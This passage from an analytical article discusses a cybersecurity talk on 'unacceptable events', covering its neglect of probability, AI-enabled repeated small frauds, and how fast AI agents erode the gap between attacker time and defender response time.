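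Earlier in the talk he says that the worst case has nothing to do with risk analysis because it leaves out probability, yet his own method picks out the worst cases and sets their probability aside. He could fairly reply that his method replaces risk analysis rather than being a form of it. But a company with eight unacceptable events and a limited budget has to decide which to deal with first, and that is difficult without some idea of how likely each one is. He seems to have expected objections, since on his last slide before the thanks he invites the audience to start "hating".

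Generative AI raises a different problem for the method, because it makes small frauds easier to repeat. Suppose managers set the threshold for unacceptable financial loss at 200 million roubles. Criminals who use AI to write convincing messages might take 500,000 roubles from the company 500 times in a year, a total of 250 million. No single theft comes near the threshold, so a team that looks only for catastrophic attacks could miss the pattern. Managers can address this by applying the threshold to total losses over a year rather than to a single incident.

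### Faster attackers

After the list of events, the company follows what Lukatsky calls the traditional path. It strengthens its systems, adds protective measures and sets up a centre to respond to attacks. He sums up the aim as "TTA > TTR", meaning that an attacker must need more time to cause the event than the defenders need to detect and stop the attack.

AI agents affect this inequality more directly than any other part of his method. Suppose intruders need 10 days to get from a stolen password to a factory's machinery, and the security team needs three days to notice and remove them. The team has a week to spare. If an agent can do the same work in six hours, the team is more than two and a half days too late, even though the factory's systems and list of unacceptable events have not changed. CNews reported on 1 December 2026 that, according to Positive Technologies and ITMO University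 in St Petersburg, AI agents were already taking part in real attacks and defence was lagging behind.

A company can respond on either side of the inequality. Most of the measures Lukatsky lists lengthen the attack: segmenting the network, requiring a second proof of identity, restricting remote administration and fixing known flaws. Some measures work better than others against an automated attacker. An agent can try thousands of passwords without a break, so a slightly stronger password adds little time, but physically unplugging a plant's connection stops an agent as surely as it stops a person.

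Responding faster usually means letting software act before an analyst has looked, for instance by disconnecting an office computer that starts scanning the network. If the alarm is false, one employee loses an hour of work. Applying the same rule to a controller in a chemical plant could stop production, which may itself be on the managers' list of unacceptable events. The list therefore also shows which systems the company can let software disconnect automatically and which need a person's decision, even if that slows the response.
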